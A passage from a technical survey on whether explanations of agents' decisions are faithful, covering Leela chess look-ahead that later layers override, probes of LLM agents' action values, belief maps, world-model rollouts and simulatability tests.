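In some puzzles, however, it removes the right answer. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the output. They kept only puzzles where a weaker network gave the winning move less than 5% probability and Leela gave more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. Leela can therefore finish these wins if someone else starts them. The team also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

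Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square again had an unusually large effect on the winning move. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test, judged by a threshold based on patching random squares. They conclude that look-ahead operates normally in these puzzles and something later overrides it.

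To test separately whether look-ahead had originally put the winning move on top, the researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still ranked first after layer 13. They cut the look-ahead entry in L12H12, and in some runs also the matching entry in another head, L13H3, then read out the preferred move again.

| What they set to zero | Share of puzzles in which the winning move lost first place |
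|---|---|
| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The second head partly made up for the loss of the first, so cutting only one connection underestimated how much the readout depended on look-ahead. Information may also travel through connections left intact, so Sandmann and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds. But the winning move still ranked first in more than half of the puzzles after both cuts. In some of these, the network may have ranked it first for a simpler reason, for instance because it is a capture that gives check. The finding that Leela computed the solution by looking ahead and then dropped it is well supported for a large minority of the puzzles tested, and less certain for the rest.

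### One position and two explanations

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can win by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check. The chess engine Stockfish finds a forced mate after this move and rates every other move as losing by more than four pawns. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8. The table shows how the probabilities of these two moves change, alongside those of the knight sacrifice on g6, which Leela plays correctly.

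| Readout after | Queen takes f1 (wins, not played) | Queen to c8 (loses, played) | Knight to g6, in the other puzzle (wins, played) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% | 35.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 53.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 33.2% |
| Layer 14 (output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 70.7% |

Layer 12 alone gave stronger evidence that Leela was about to take on f1 than that it was about to play the knight to g6, but Leela played only the knight move.

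The capture on f1 is already the most probable move at layer 0, long before the look-ahead heads act. The network also gives high probabilities to three other queen captures at that layer, so it probably favours captures in general. The probability of the capture on f1 rises from 60% to 88% at layer 12, which contains L12H12. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the look-ahead entry in that head, the final probability of the capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the later move therefore reached and affected the output.

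Yet it didn't decide the move. The queen goes to c8 with the entry intact. Cutting the entry makes the winning move even less likely, and the queen almost certainly still goes to c8, given that move's lead over the next choice, queen to d7, at 24.7%.

An explainer given the fact that Leela looks ahead might produce this explanation: "Leela moved its queen back to c8 because it looked ahead and saw that taking on f1 would fail." This is unfaithful, though it sounds reasonable for a cautious retreat. The information from the later move favoured the capture. There is no evidence that the network represented the capture failing, and when run on the position after the capture, it estimates a 99.8% chance of winning.

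A faithful explanation would be longer and would mention the look-ahead without presenting it as the reason for the move: "Most of Leela's layers favoured taking on f1, and information about a later move made that capture more likely. The last two layers shifted most of the probability to quieter moves, and the queen's move to c8 ended up with the highest probability. A learned preference for safe play probably contributed."

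Leela had information about the winning line, but its evaluation of the current position mostly did not reflect the win, so it would also be wrong to say that it recognised the win and rejected it. Besides move probabilities, the network estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. Before the move, it estimated a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. Across all the forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of winning was 21.6% before the winning move and 75.6% after it.

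### Why the solution disappears

To find out what the late layers favour instead, Sandmann and colleagues used scores for features of a position from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of a king or the threats against a player. If c(s) is one of these scores for position s, and s_m is the position after move m, then

Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

is the average change in the score when someone draws moves from layer ℓ's readout π_ℓ. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

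They then made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats by adding a vector to its activations at layer 13. At the strength that had worked best on a general set of puzzles, the vector recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set, when they chose the strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, the vector raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random vectors helped much less.

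This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the lost solutions, but weaker evidence that the preference overruled a finished plan in each case. With the same vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the vector does more than recover solutions the network had already found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices and forcing moves, so a network pushed towards aggressive play will solve more of them for that reason alone. The network also lost 129 puzzles it had previously solved, while gaining 519. Sandmann and colleagues don't claim to know how the network implements the preference.

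Leela is trained to match a search, not to solve puzzles, so the last layer might have been doing what it was trained to do. They ruled this out by running the training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move on average, and in 77.5% of the puzzles, the readout after layer 13 was closer to this target than the output was. Caution probably helps in most training positions and carries over to unusual ones where it doesn't.

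With enough search, the complete engine finds the winning moves that its network discards. As with MuZero, an explanation therefore has to state whether the search was running.

### Agents that rank actions better than they choose

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in language models that act as agents. They studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, without training them for the tasks. They looked for the values of single actions, not plans, so their results bear on explanations that compare outcomes, such as "it went right because that was the quicker way to the goal".

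In the first task, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as

V(s, a) = −d(s_a, g),

where d is the length of the shortest path from the next square s_a to the goal g on the map seen so far, with unseen squares counted as free. In the second task, WebShop, the agent shops on a simulated website for a product that fits an instruction. Here the value of clicking on a product is the average reward over 40 sampled continuations by the same agent.

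One study trained linear probes to rank the actions from the model's activations before the model answered. It then compared the probes' ranking and the agent's choice with the correct ranking.

| Task and model | Both right | Agent wrong, probe right | Agent right, probe wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
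| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

In the grid, the probe was right in at least about 98% of states, while the agents chose the best move in 41% to 64%. In WebShop, the agent and the probe were both right or both wrong in 48% to 51% of states. If each state is a choice between two products, two unrelated rankings would agree about as often. An explanation that reported the decoded ranking as the reason for a click would often give the opposite of the preference the agent acted on.

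### Whether the probe computes the values itself

As with the Sokoban probes, the probe might have computed the values from simpler facts that the model never combined, such as where the goal is and which squares are blocked. These figures therefore don't necessarily mean that the agent had worked out which action was better but didn't use the result.

Luo and colleagues checked that the probe in the grid wasn't just using Manhattan distance, the number of steps to the goal ignoring obstacles. It still ranked moves correctly when an obstacle forced a detour. In another test, they used the activations at one point in the prompt to predict the distance to the goal from every square of the grid. These predictions were again much more accurate than Manhattan distance on squares that required detours. Such distances are harder for a linear probe to assemble from separate facts about obstacles,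 so this result makes it more likely that the model does some computation of distance itself.

However, the probe was trained on examples while Manhattan distance is a fixed formula, so a fairer comparison would train the same kind of probe directly on the list of known squares, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board. The activations contain most of the map, since other probes recovered all 25 squares without error in 72% to 80% of states.

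In WebShop, the probe beat a formula that scores how well a product's words match the instruction, but the probe had also learned from the outcomes of many sampled purchases. It may have learned which product features tend to lead to good outcomes, while the model represented those features without evaluating them. The WebShop figures are therefore weaker evidence that the agent itself had ranked the actions correctly than the grid figures are.

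Changing the activations can test whether the decoded values affect the choice. Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations in the direction that raises the probe's decoded value. When they scaled the push to change the decoded value by a specified amount, the agent's preferences hardly moved at any layer. Larger pushes worked at some layers, but not consistently. The decoded value, at least in this form, is thus a poor guide to what drives the choice.

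They had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations differ when values differ. For the grid, they took pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was blocked in one and free in the other. They then fitted a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B · Δv,

where Δv is the difference in decoded values between the two prompts and Δh the difference in activations. To make the agent favour an action, they multiplied B by the desired change in values and added the result to the activations. This shifted preferences more consistently, especially in later layers, and random or shuffled versions of the same size didn't reproduce the pattern.

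When the probe chose the target action and this method pushed the agent towards it, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. Part of the gain in the grid may have come from a separate correction, in which the researchers replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the probe's highest-ranked valid move.

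The success of the learned method shows that researchers can make the agent act on the probe's ranking, but not that the agent normally chooses by value. Blocking a square changes other things in the activations besides the values of moves, so the edit may work by making the network respond as if a square were blocked. An explanation of an unedited decision needs evidence that the agent was already acting on a ranking of its own.

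### Testing the decision being explained

Average effects can't provide that evidence, because a plan may decide one move and be overridden at the next. The dependence claim needs a test at the decision that the explanation is about:

1. Record the action the agent took and the action that the decoded plan or value favours. If they differ, the explanation needs particular care, because the plan was probably not the reason for the action.
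2. Remove the plan, or replace it with one that favours another action, and run the agent again from the same state. Cut every known route by which the plan can reach the output, since Leela's second look-ahead head partly replaced the first.
3. Make control edits of the same size that leave the plan alone.
4. Check whether the action changed, and not just its probability.

For the last step, let a be the action the agent took and b its strongest rival. The margin between them is

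M = ln π(a) − ln π(b),

where π gives the agent's probabilities. M is positive before the edit. If it becomes negative when the plan is gone but stays positive under the control edits, the action depended on the plan. If it shrinks but stays positive, the plan supported the action without deciding it.

In the position with the capture on f1, the margin between the queen's move to c8 and the capture is ln(0.370/0.058), or about 1.9. Cutting the look-ahead entry lowered the capture's log odds by 1.79. The effect of look-ahead was almost as large as the remaining margin, but the chosen move was the same with and without it. Sandmann and colleagues report another forgotten puzzle in which the winning queen sacrifice has a probability of 35.99% and the pawn move that Leela plays has 36.12%. Almost any disturbance could change the move there, so a changed move would mean little without the controls.

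A plan may be sufficient to produce an action even if removing the plan leaves the action unchanged. The network might have a second sufficient cause for the same move, just as MuZero's search may only confirm the move its policy network already favored. In that case, the claim "it would have acted otherwise without this forecast" is false, but the plan might still have produced the move if the other cause had been absent. Testing this requires removing the other cause and comparing the network's actions with and without the plan.

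The choice of decisions matters as much as the edit. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, which made sense because they wanted to know whether it looks ahead at all. But that set has no cases in which the winning line is present and the network plays something else. An explainer that always cited the winning line would look reliable there and fail on the forgotten puzzles. A fair test therefore includes decisions where the action doesn't follow the plan, with their results reported separately.

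## Building explanations from expected future outcomes

Altering a network's activations, as researchers did with DRC and Leela, takes a lot of work for each decision. Many explanation methods avoid this work and instead describe what should follow from an action, such as the states the agent will reach or its chance of success. Saulières treats these "expected outcomes" methods as a separate family. Their forecasts can be accurate even if the agent didn't use them to choose the action. To tell which of the four claims a method supports, we need to know where its forecast comes from and whether the agent's choice depends on it.

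### Belief maps

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, explain agents that learn by Q-learning. In its simplest form, such an agent keeps a table with a value Q(s,a) for every action a in every state s. To act, it looks up the values for its present state and takes the action with the highest one. When a training step takes it from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the table:

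Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The new value takes in the value of the next state but keeps no record of where the rewards came from.

Yau and colleagues keep that record in a second table, the belief map. Its entry H(s,a) is a list of how often the agent should visit each state and take each action there in future, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates Q, the program also updates H:

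H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1_{s,a} + γH(s′,a\*) − H(s,a)].

Here 1_{s,a} is a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0s everywhere else, and a\* is the highest-valued action in s′. The rule is the same as for Q, except that it counts visits instead of rewards.

The example below shows how both tables develop in a chain of three states with one action in each. The agent receives a reward of 10 in the third state, where the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and both tables start at zero.

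| After episode | Map for state 1 (visits to states 1, 2, 3) | Value of state 1 | Map for state 2 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 9 |

Multiplying the final visits from state 1 by the rewards gives 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which is the value of state 1. Yau and colleagues call a map consistent if this holds for every state and action:

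Σₓ H(s,a)[x] · R(x) = Q(s,a),

where x runs over all pairs of a state and an action. They prove that the condition holds after every update if both tables start at zero. It holds even when the values are still wrong. After the second episode, the value of state 1 is 0 because the reward hasn't yet reached it, and the map for state 1 doesn't yet include state 3. A belief map therefore reproduces the agent's mistakes, which makes it useful for finding them.

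However, consistency is a weak check on the map itself. Visits of 5, 0 and 0.81 would also give 8.1, because the first two states have no reward. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which start with random weights, but Yau and colleagues trained networks to produce belief maps and got similar but fuzzier results.

One test environment is Taxi, a grid in which the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger. Early in an episode, the map overlays several possible routes, and it narrows to a single path as the taxi nears its goal. Subtracting one action's map from another's shows which future visits differ. In one state, this revealed two equally good routes. In another, it revealed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck where it was.

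### An accurate map for an agent that doesn't plan

The finished map for the three-state chain shows exactly where the agent will go, but the agent never reads it. In state 1, the agent looks up the number 8.1 and acts. Yau and colleagues designed the map to run alongside Q-learning without altering what the agent learns, so deleting the map would not change the agent's moves.

The map therefore supports the forecast claim, provided that the agent acts under the same conditions as in training. It doesn't support the other three claims. The agent has no representation of state 3 when it acts in state 1. If it had a choice of actions, it would compare their values but not the futures those values summarize, so changing the map would not affect its choice.

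The map supports the statement "The agent chose this action because it had the highest value, and that value comes from the reward it found in state 3 during training." This explanation is useful and faithful, but saying the agent chose the action "because it foresaw reaching state 3" would not be faithful. Yau and colleagues say they don't try to explain the agent's internal computations, but their terms "belief" and "intention" make it easy to read the map as a plan.

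An agent's belief map adds up visits over all future steps and contains no sequence of actions, so the agent couldn't get a plan from the map even if it did read it. With a discount factor of 1, as in the blackjack experiments, a visit on the next step counts the same as one much later.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Yau and colleagues argue that the information in a belief map has to be collected during training. They prove that when an environment has more than one optimal policy, an agent's values after training are not enough to reconstruct the future it expects.

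The proof is an example with two routes. From the start, the agent can go up or down, and neither move earns a reward. On either route, the next move earns a reward of 2 if the agent chooses well and 1 if it chooses badly, so both routes have a value of 2. Someone who knows only that the start has a value of 2 can't tell which route the agent expects to take.

The theorem is correct, but the paper goes too far in concluding that no post-hoc method could produce such explanations. Someone could run the finished policy and see which way the agent goes. The theorem also assumes that values are the only evidence, so it doesn't rule out reading a plan from a network's activations, as Bush and colleagues did with DRC. Activations can contain much more information than a value.

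*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trains its explainers after the policy is finished, which is possible because it uses new experience from the environment as well as the policy. The method predicts what the policy will lead to now, but it can't recover which past experiences gave the agent its values. That still requires a record from training.

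### Forward simulation and poor training data

Another way to get a forecast is to run the policy forward in a model of the environment. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses this to answer questions such as why the agent goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The method builds a second policy by raising the values of the actions the user asked about. The increase fades with distance from the present state, so the agent gradually returns to its usual behaviour. The method then simulates both policies, translates the states into concepts such as "next to a trap", and reports the consequences that differ.

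The explanation program makes the comparison, though it may look like the agent's own. This kind of simulation supports the forecast claim if the model is accurate, but it does not support the other three claims.

Yau and colleagues compared forward simulation with belief maps in blackjack, where a player draws cards ("hits") or stops ("sticks") and loses by going over 21. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experience. In their example, the player holds 7 and the dealer shows a 5. The poorly trained agent's map gives too much weight to going bust after a hit, which explains why this agent sticks early. A forward simulation with properly dealt cards doesn't contain this error.

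Suppose the player holds 12, so a hit goes bust on any card worth ten, which is 4 of the 13 ranks, or 31%. Suppose also that six of ten hits on 12 in the stored games went bust, and that hands that survive the hit win as often as they lose. A win is worth 1, a loss −1, and sticking −0.40.

| | Chance of going bust | Value of hitting | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map from the stored games | 60% | −0.60 | Stick |
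| Simulation with a fair deck | 31% | −0.31 | Hit |

The agent sticks. An explanation based on the simulation might attribute this to a 31% risk of going bust. That is the true risk, but it can't be the reason the agent stuck, because it would have favoured hitting. The belief map gives the wrong risk but accounts for the value that decided the action. Neither shows that the agent represented going bust when it chose to stick.

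The two forecasts differ here only because the simulation uses the right probabilities. Van der Waa and colleagues allow a learned model when no exact one is available. A model trained on the same ten hits would also predict a 60% risk, so the user would get no warning that the agent's data were poor.

Belief maps and simulations can differ even with good data. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the physics is deterministic, so a simulation from the same state always gives the same run. The belief map is more spread out because the agent observes only which of 162 coarse groups its state belongs to, and many runs pass through the same group.

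A single simulated run can also leave out much of what might happen. Ruggeri and colleagues criticise van der Waa and colleagues for showing only the most likely run. If a taxi has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic at each move, the most likely run over eight moves has no delays, but its probability is only 0.9⁸, or 43%.

### Imagined rollouts

DreamerV3 has its own world model, so an explainer doesn't have to build one. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) describes a prototype that uses this model to show a developer the agent's "plan". The model predicts the next state, the policy picks an action for that state, and these two steps repeat, possibly until they reach a predicted goal. The developer sees the predicted states as images.

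The prototype generates this rollout only when a user asks about the agent's last action. DreamerV3 plans only during training, so it chose that action directly from its policy, before the rollout existed. The rollout therefore does not support the representation claim, even though it comes from the agent's own components. A saved record of the sequences that a decision-time planner such as PlaNet evaluated before acting would support it.

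Wenninghoff suggests that rollouts could help distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that acts at random, even if the agent doesn't plan ahead. That seems plausible, but rollouts can't distinguish planning from a well-trained habit, because a reactive policy that reliably reaches the goal in the real environment should also reach it in an accurate world model.

The forecasts can also be wrong. The prototype's 64-by-64-pixel images are blurry, and when the agent walks in a circle in an imagined rollout, the place it returns to may have changed. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) found that DreamerV3 predicted rewards 50 times higher than the real ones in a task with sparse feedback. A user who saw such a rollout would wrongly expect the agent to succeed. The rollout could still help a developer, because the policy learned from imagined experience of this kind.

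*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3. This model predicts an earlier state from the later state and the action that led to it. If the user expected a different action, the explanation is an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take that action.

In a study with 70 people, participants who saw these images identified the cause of an agent's failure in 65% of cases, compared with 27% for those who saw only the recordings and snapshots. But Singh and colleagues had trained each agent in a single unchanging environment and then moved, blocked or removed an object. The images could have helped simply by showing the original layout, and a photograph of that layout might have worked just as well.

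The reverse model also learns which states usually came before an action, but its training doesn't include a check of what the policy would do in the state it generates. Researchers could test this directly by putting the agent in that state and observing whether it takes the expected action.

### Forecasts for each time step

A belief map shows where an agent will go but not when. Ruggeri and colleagues predict the probability of an event at each future step:

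E_h(s,a) = P(the event occurs at step h | the agent takes a in s and then follows its policy).

The test used a version of Taxi with fuel and random traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed the taxi probably collecting its passenger at step 4 or 5 and delivering them at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and collecting the passenger at step 18 or later. Comparing the forecasts lets a user see that the policy changes between 9 and 10 units, which a single value would not show.

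The average errors were small, but in the worst cases the predicted probability of a delivery was off by about 0.12 for actions the policy chose and 0.44 for actions it didn't choose. Although Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable, a contrastive explanation depends on forecasts for actions the policy didn't choose, so it could be badly wrong in a particular case. The agent doesn't use these forecasts, so even perfect ones would support only the forecast claim.

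Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, build the forecast into the agent. They replace the single value of an action with a list of N + 1 numbers. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the sum of all expected discounted rewards after that. The agent adds up each action's list and takes the action with the highest total.

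In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the lists are:

| Action | Expected discounted rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes offer 4 points, and the drone flies down because those rewards come sooner.

The agent learns the lists by relying on the fact that a reward five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. The training target for the first number is the reward the agent receives. The target for each later number is the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next state's list. The last number's target also includes the discounted last prediction from that list, which would otherwise be left out. Training only the sum didn't work, presumably because many different lists have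 the same sum.

Towers and colleagues use the lists for three types of explanation:

- They show when the agent expects rewards. In one Space Invaders position, it expected one every eight or nine steps, with the later ones spread over several steps. Where every reward is either 0 or 1, the undiscounted expected reward is also the probability of getting one.
- They show which parts of the screen affect a particular forecast. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the next step's reward, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead.
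- They compare two actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, firing brought an expected reward forward but made no long-term difference.

The longer output does little harm to performance. Towers and colleagues used trained Atari agents as teachers for new agents with this output. With N = 25, the new agents scored higher than their teachers in Breakout (399 vs. 387), Space Invaders (1,444 vs. 1,324) and Ms. Pacman (2,756 vs. 2,433). Training ran about 10% slower.

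But the explanations describe the new agent, which may not make its choices the way its teacher did. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, argues that ordinary agents already compute beliefs about the future implicitly when they estimate value. The argument rests on a proof that the expected sum of rewards equals the sum of the expected rewards. This doesn't establish that the agent computed the individual expected rewards, since a Q-learning table can store 3.52 without storing any of the four numbers that add up to it.

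### Forecasts that the agent uses to choose

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that predictions can't soundly explain an agent's preference if the agent may not use them. They apply this objection to the simulations of van der Waa and colleagues. Their own agent computes every value from predictions:

Q(s,a) = C(F(s,a)),

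where F(s,a) is a list of predicted future totals, such as the damage each base will take, and C is a learned function that turns the list into a value. People choose the features in advance. Training adjusts F only to make its predictions accurate, which makes it less likely that the numbers carry some other hidden meaning.

Lin and colleagues explain a preference by dividing the difference between two values into contributions from each feature, which add up exactly to that difference. They then look for the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. If the favourable contributions are 5, 3 and 1 and the unfavourable ones total 4, the 5 alone is enough.

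They tried this in Tug of War, the two-lane strategy game described earlier. In one game it lost, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had enough money to defend, but it bought only one building there. The explanation attributed this choice mainly to damage the agent expected to inflict later in the top lane. The agent had also predicted that a larger purchase would protect the bottom lane, but this counted for less in its value estimate. Further analysis suggested that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training. The explanation thus faithfully described why the agent made a bad decision. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, agents built this way did as well as standard ones, and the version with 17 features won nearly all its Tug of War games.

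These designs support claims that a forecast made outside the decision cannot.

| Source of the forecast | Forecast claim | Representation claim | Evaluation claim | Dependence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map beside a Q-learning agent | Yes, if training resembled present conditions | No | No | No |
| Forward simulation, or a DreamerV3 rollout made after the move | Yes, if the model is accurate | No | No | No |
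| Towers and colleagues' reward lists | Yes, if the predictions are accurate | Yes, for rewards and their timing | Yes, between total rewards | Yes, after a test of the particular forecast |
| Lin and colleagues' predicted features | Yes, if the predictions are accurate | Yes, for the chosen features | Yes, between values computed from the features | Yes, after a test of the particular forecast |

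The test is easy because the rule that turns forecasts into choices is known. For the drone, the two sums differ by 0.26 and each coin contributes at least 0.81, so setting the forecast for any one coin to zero makes the drone fly up instead. The drone therefore flew down because it expected that coin's reward.

It would still be wrong to say that the drone planned a route past the coins. Its list contains rewards and times but no actions or positions, and nothing in it identifies a reward as a coin. Lin and colleagues likewise put "planning" in quotation marks when they describe the Tug of War agent saving money for later purchases.

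An agent could also use something like a belief map to choose actions. Neuroscientists call such a table of expected future visits a successor representation, and *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* shows how it can make choices look model-based even though the agent learns by a model-free method. Suppose the reward in state 3 of the three-state chain falls from 10 to 1. An agent that multiplies its stored visits by the new rewards immediately values state 1 at 0.81, without simulating any steps, while a Q-learning agent still has 8.1 in its table.

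Changing the transitions between states can expose an agent's reliance on a stored map. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that agents with such maps have difficulty after this kind of change. If a wall now separates states 2 and 3, the stored map still contains 0.81 visits to state 3, whereas an agent that simulates each move with an updated model would find the way blocked.

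### Explaining whole trajectories

Some recent methods explain a whole run of behaviour instead of a single action. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) rank an agent's past trajectories by the average importance of their states. A state scores highly if its best and worst actions differ greatly in value and its own value is high compared with the final state's. The researchers choose a top-ranked trajectory with a good outcome, then return to each state along it, forbid the action the agent took, and let the agent continue.

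Every forced deviation from the chosen trajectory took longer to reach the goal in Acrobot and earned less reward in Lunar Lander. When Clifford and colleagues ranked trajectories only by the gap between action values, some deviations did better than the selected trajectory.

This is good evidence that the agent's path was better than the alternatives tested, but not that the agent compared them, since a reactive policy that had learned to choose good actions would get the same result. Each alternative began with one forced change and then followed the agent's own policy, so a completely different route might have been better.

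Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, study agents that balance two objectives, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast but save energy. They cut the agent's trajectories into 20-step segments and group similar ones, so long leaps might end up in one group and short strides in another. Then they train one copy of the agent on all the segments and, for each group, another copy on everything except that group. If the copy trained without leaps is slower but uses less energy, they conclude that leaping shapes how the agent trades speed against energy. If a copy does worse on both objectives, they suspect that it had poorer training data.

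The method can therefore show which behaviour a copy needs to see during retraining to reach a similar balance. But the agent being explained is never retrained this way, and its copies may have learned the same balance differently. Even if leaping is essential to the robot's speed, the robot may start each leap without representing where it will land.

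## Scoring an explanation by the behaviour it predicts

Researchers score explanations without examining the network's internals by measuring simulatability, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the agent's behaviour. For example, if the explanation is that a Sokoban agent is about to enter a corridor, the observer can predict that move and check whether it happens. The observer may be a person or another program, and the task may be to forecast the agent's next moves, predict its response to an edited situation, or identify its goal.

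An observer who knows the game can often guess a sensible move without any explanation. The useful quantity is therefore the gain

A(s, E) − A(s),

where A(s, E) is the observer's accuracy given the situation s and the explanation E, and A(s) is the accuracy given the situation alone.

### Forecasting the next five moves

Chung and colleagues measured this gain for four kinds of Sokoban agent: MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA. They recorded 50,000 steps of each trained agent's play and used them to train a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions from the current board and the action it had just chosen. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. They tested the predictors on another 10,000 steps.

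In some runs, the predictor also received part of what the agent had computed when choosing its action. For MuZero, this was the most-visited line in the search tree; for Thinker, every line it had simulated; for DRC, its memory at each tick; and for IMPALA, the output of its last convolutional layer.

Access to MuZero's line raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's simulated lines produced a similar gain. The all-or-nothing rule makes both MuZero figures look low. If errors on the five actions were independent, 40% would correspond to about 83% accuracy per action, and 87% to about 97%. MuZero's favoured line is therefore a good guide to its next few moves, even though MuZero searches again before each one. But MuZero may not have followed 87% of its lines exactly, because the predictor could learn which lines MuZero tends to drop.

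The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved the forecasts only moderately. Chung and colleagues suggest that the improvement could arise because the activations contain plans, or just because they describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. For example, an agent that has played 25 million steps may have learned to mark which boxes it can reach. A predictor trained on 50,000 examples would benefit from those marks whether or not the agent planned.

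Chung and colleagues treat IMPALA as non-planning, yet its activations also improve forecasts. If they help for a reason other than planning, the same reason could explain DRC's gain. An explanation that uses an agent's activations is therefore not evidence that the agent has a plan just because it improves forecasts.

Bush and colleagues' later probes and interventions are much better evidence that DRC's activations contain a plan. They may also help explain why DRC's gain was small. Bush and colleagues suggest that DRC mainly plans routes for boxes and adds its own movements where needed, and its planned box movements contain far fewer mistakes than its plans for its own movements. A correct box route would add little to the score on a test that requires five exact moves in order. For IMPALA, both of Chung and colleagues' explanations remain possible. Even the label "non-planning" is uncertain,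 since the ResNet that Bush and colleagues probed, like IMPALA, has no memory and seems to refine routes from layer to layer.

Chung and colleagues also had the predictors forecast an event, namely whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen empty square within five steps. They painted the square blue, which had no effect on the game. MuZero's and Thinker's simulated futures helped with this prediction, but the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because an agent gains nothing by representing a colour that never affects its reward. MuZero had an advantage it wouldn't normally have, because the researchers had given it Thinker's world model, which they trained to reproduce the whole visible board, including details irrelevant to reward.

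### Accurate forecasts of an agent that may not plan

The best forecasts in the experiment were for DRC and IMPALA, after Chung and colleagues ran each agent for five steps in a world model that neither used and gave the predictor the result. These forecasts were more accurate than those for MuZero and Thinker, which were based on the planners' own simulated futures. The world model was close to the real game, so an agent behaved almost the same way in both.

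Simulation with a perfect model of the environment can perfectly predict any reactive policy that always chooses the same action in the same situation, such as a lookup table. A perfect score for an explanation built from such a simulation would therefore support only its claim about what the agent will do.

Chung and colleagues then repeated the experiment under three conditions that made the world model inaccurate:

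- They made the model much smaller.
- They replaced the agent's action with no action 25% of the time, which the model couldn't represent because it always predicts a single outcome.
- They displayed the player up to one step away from its true position.

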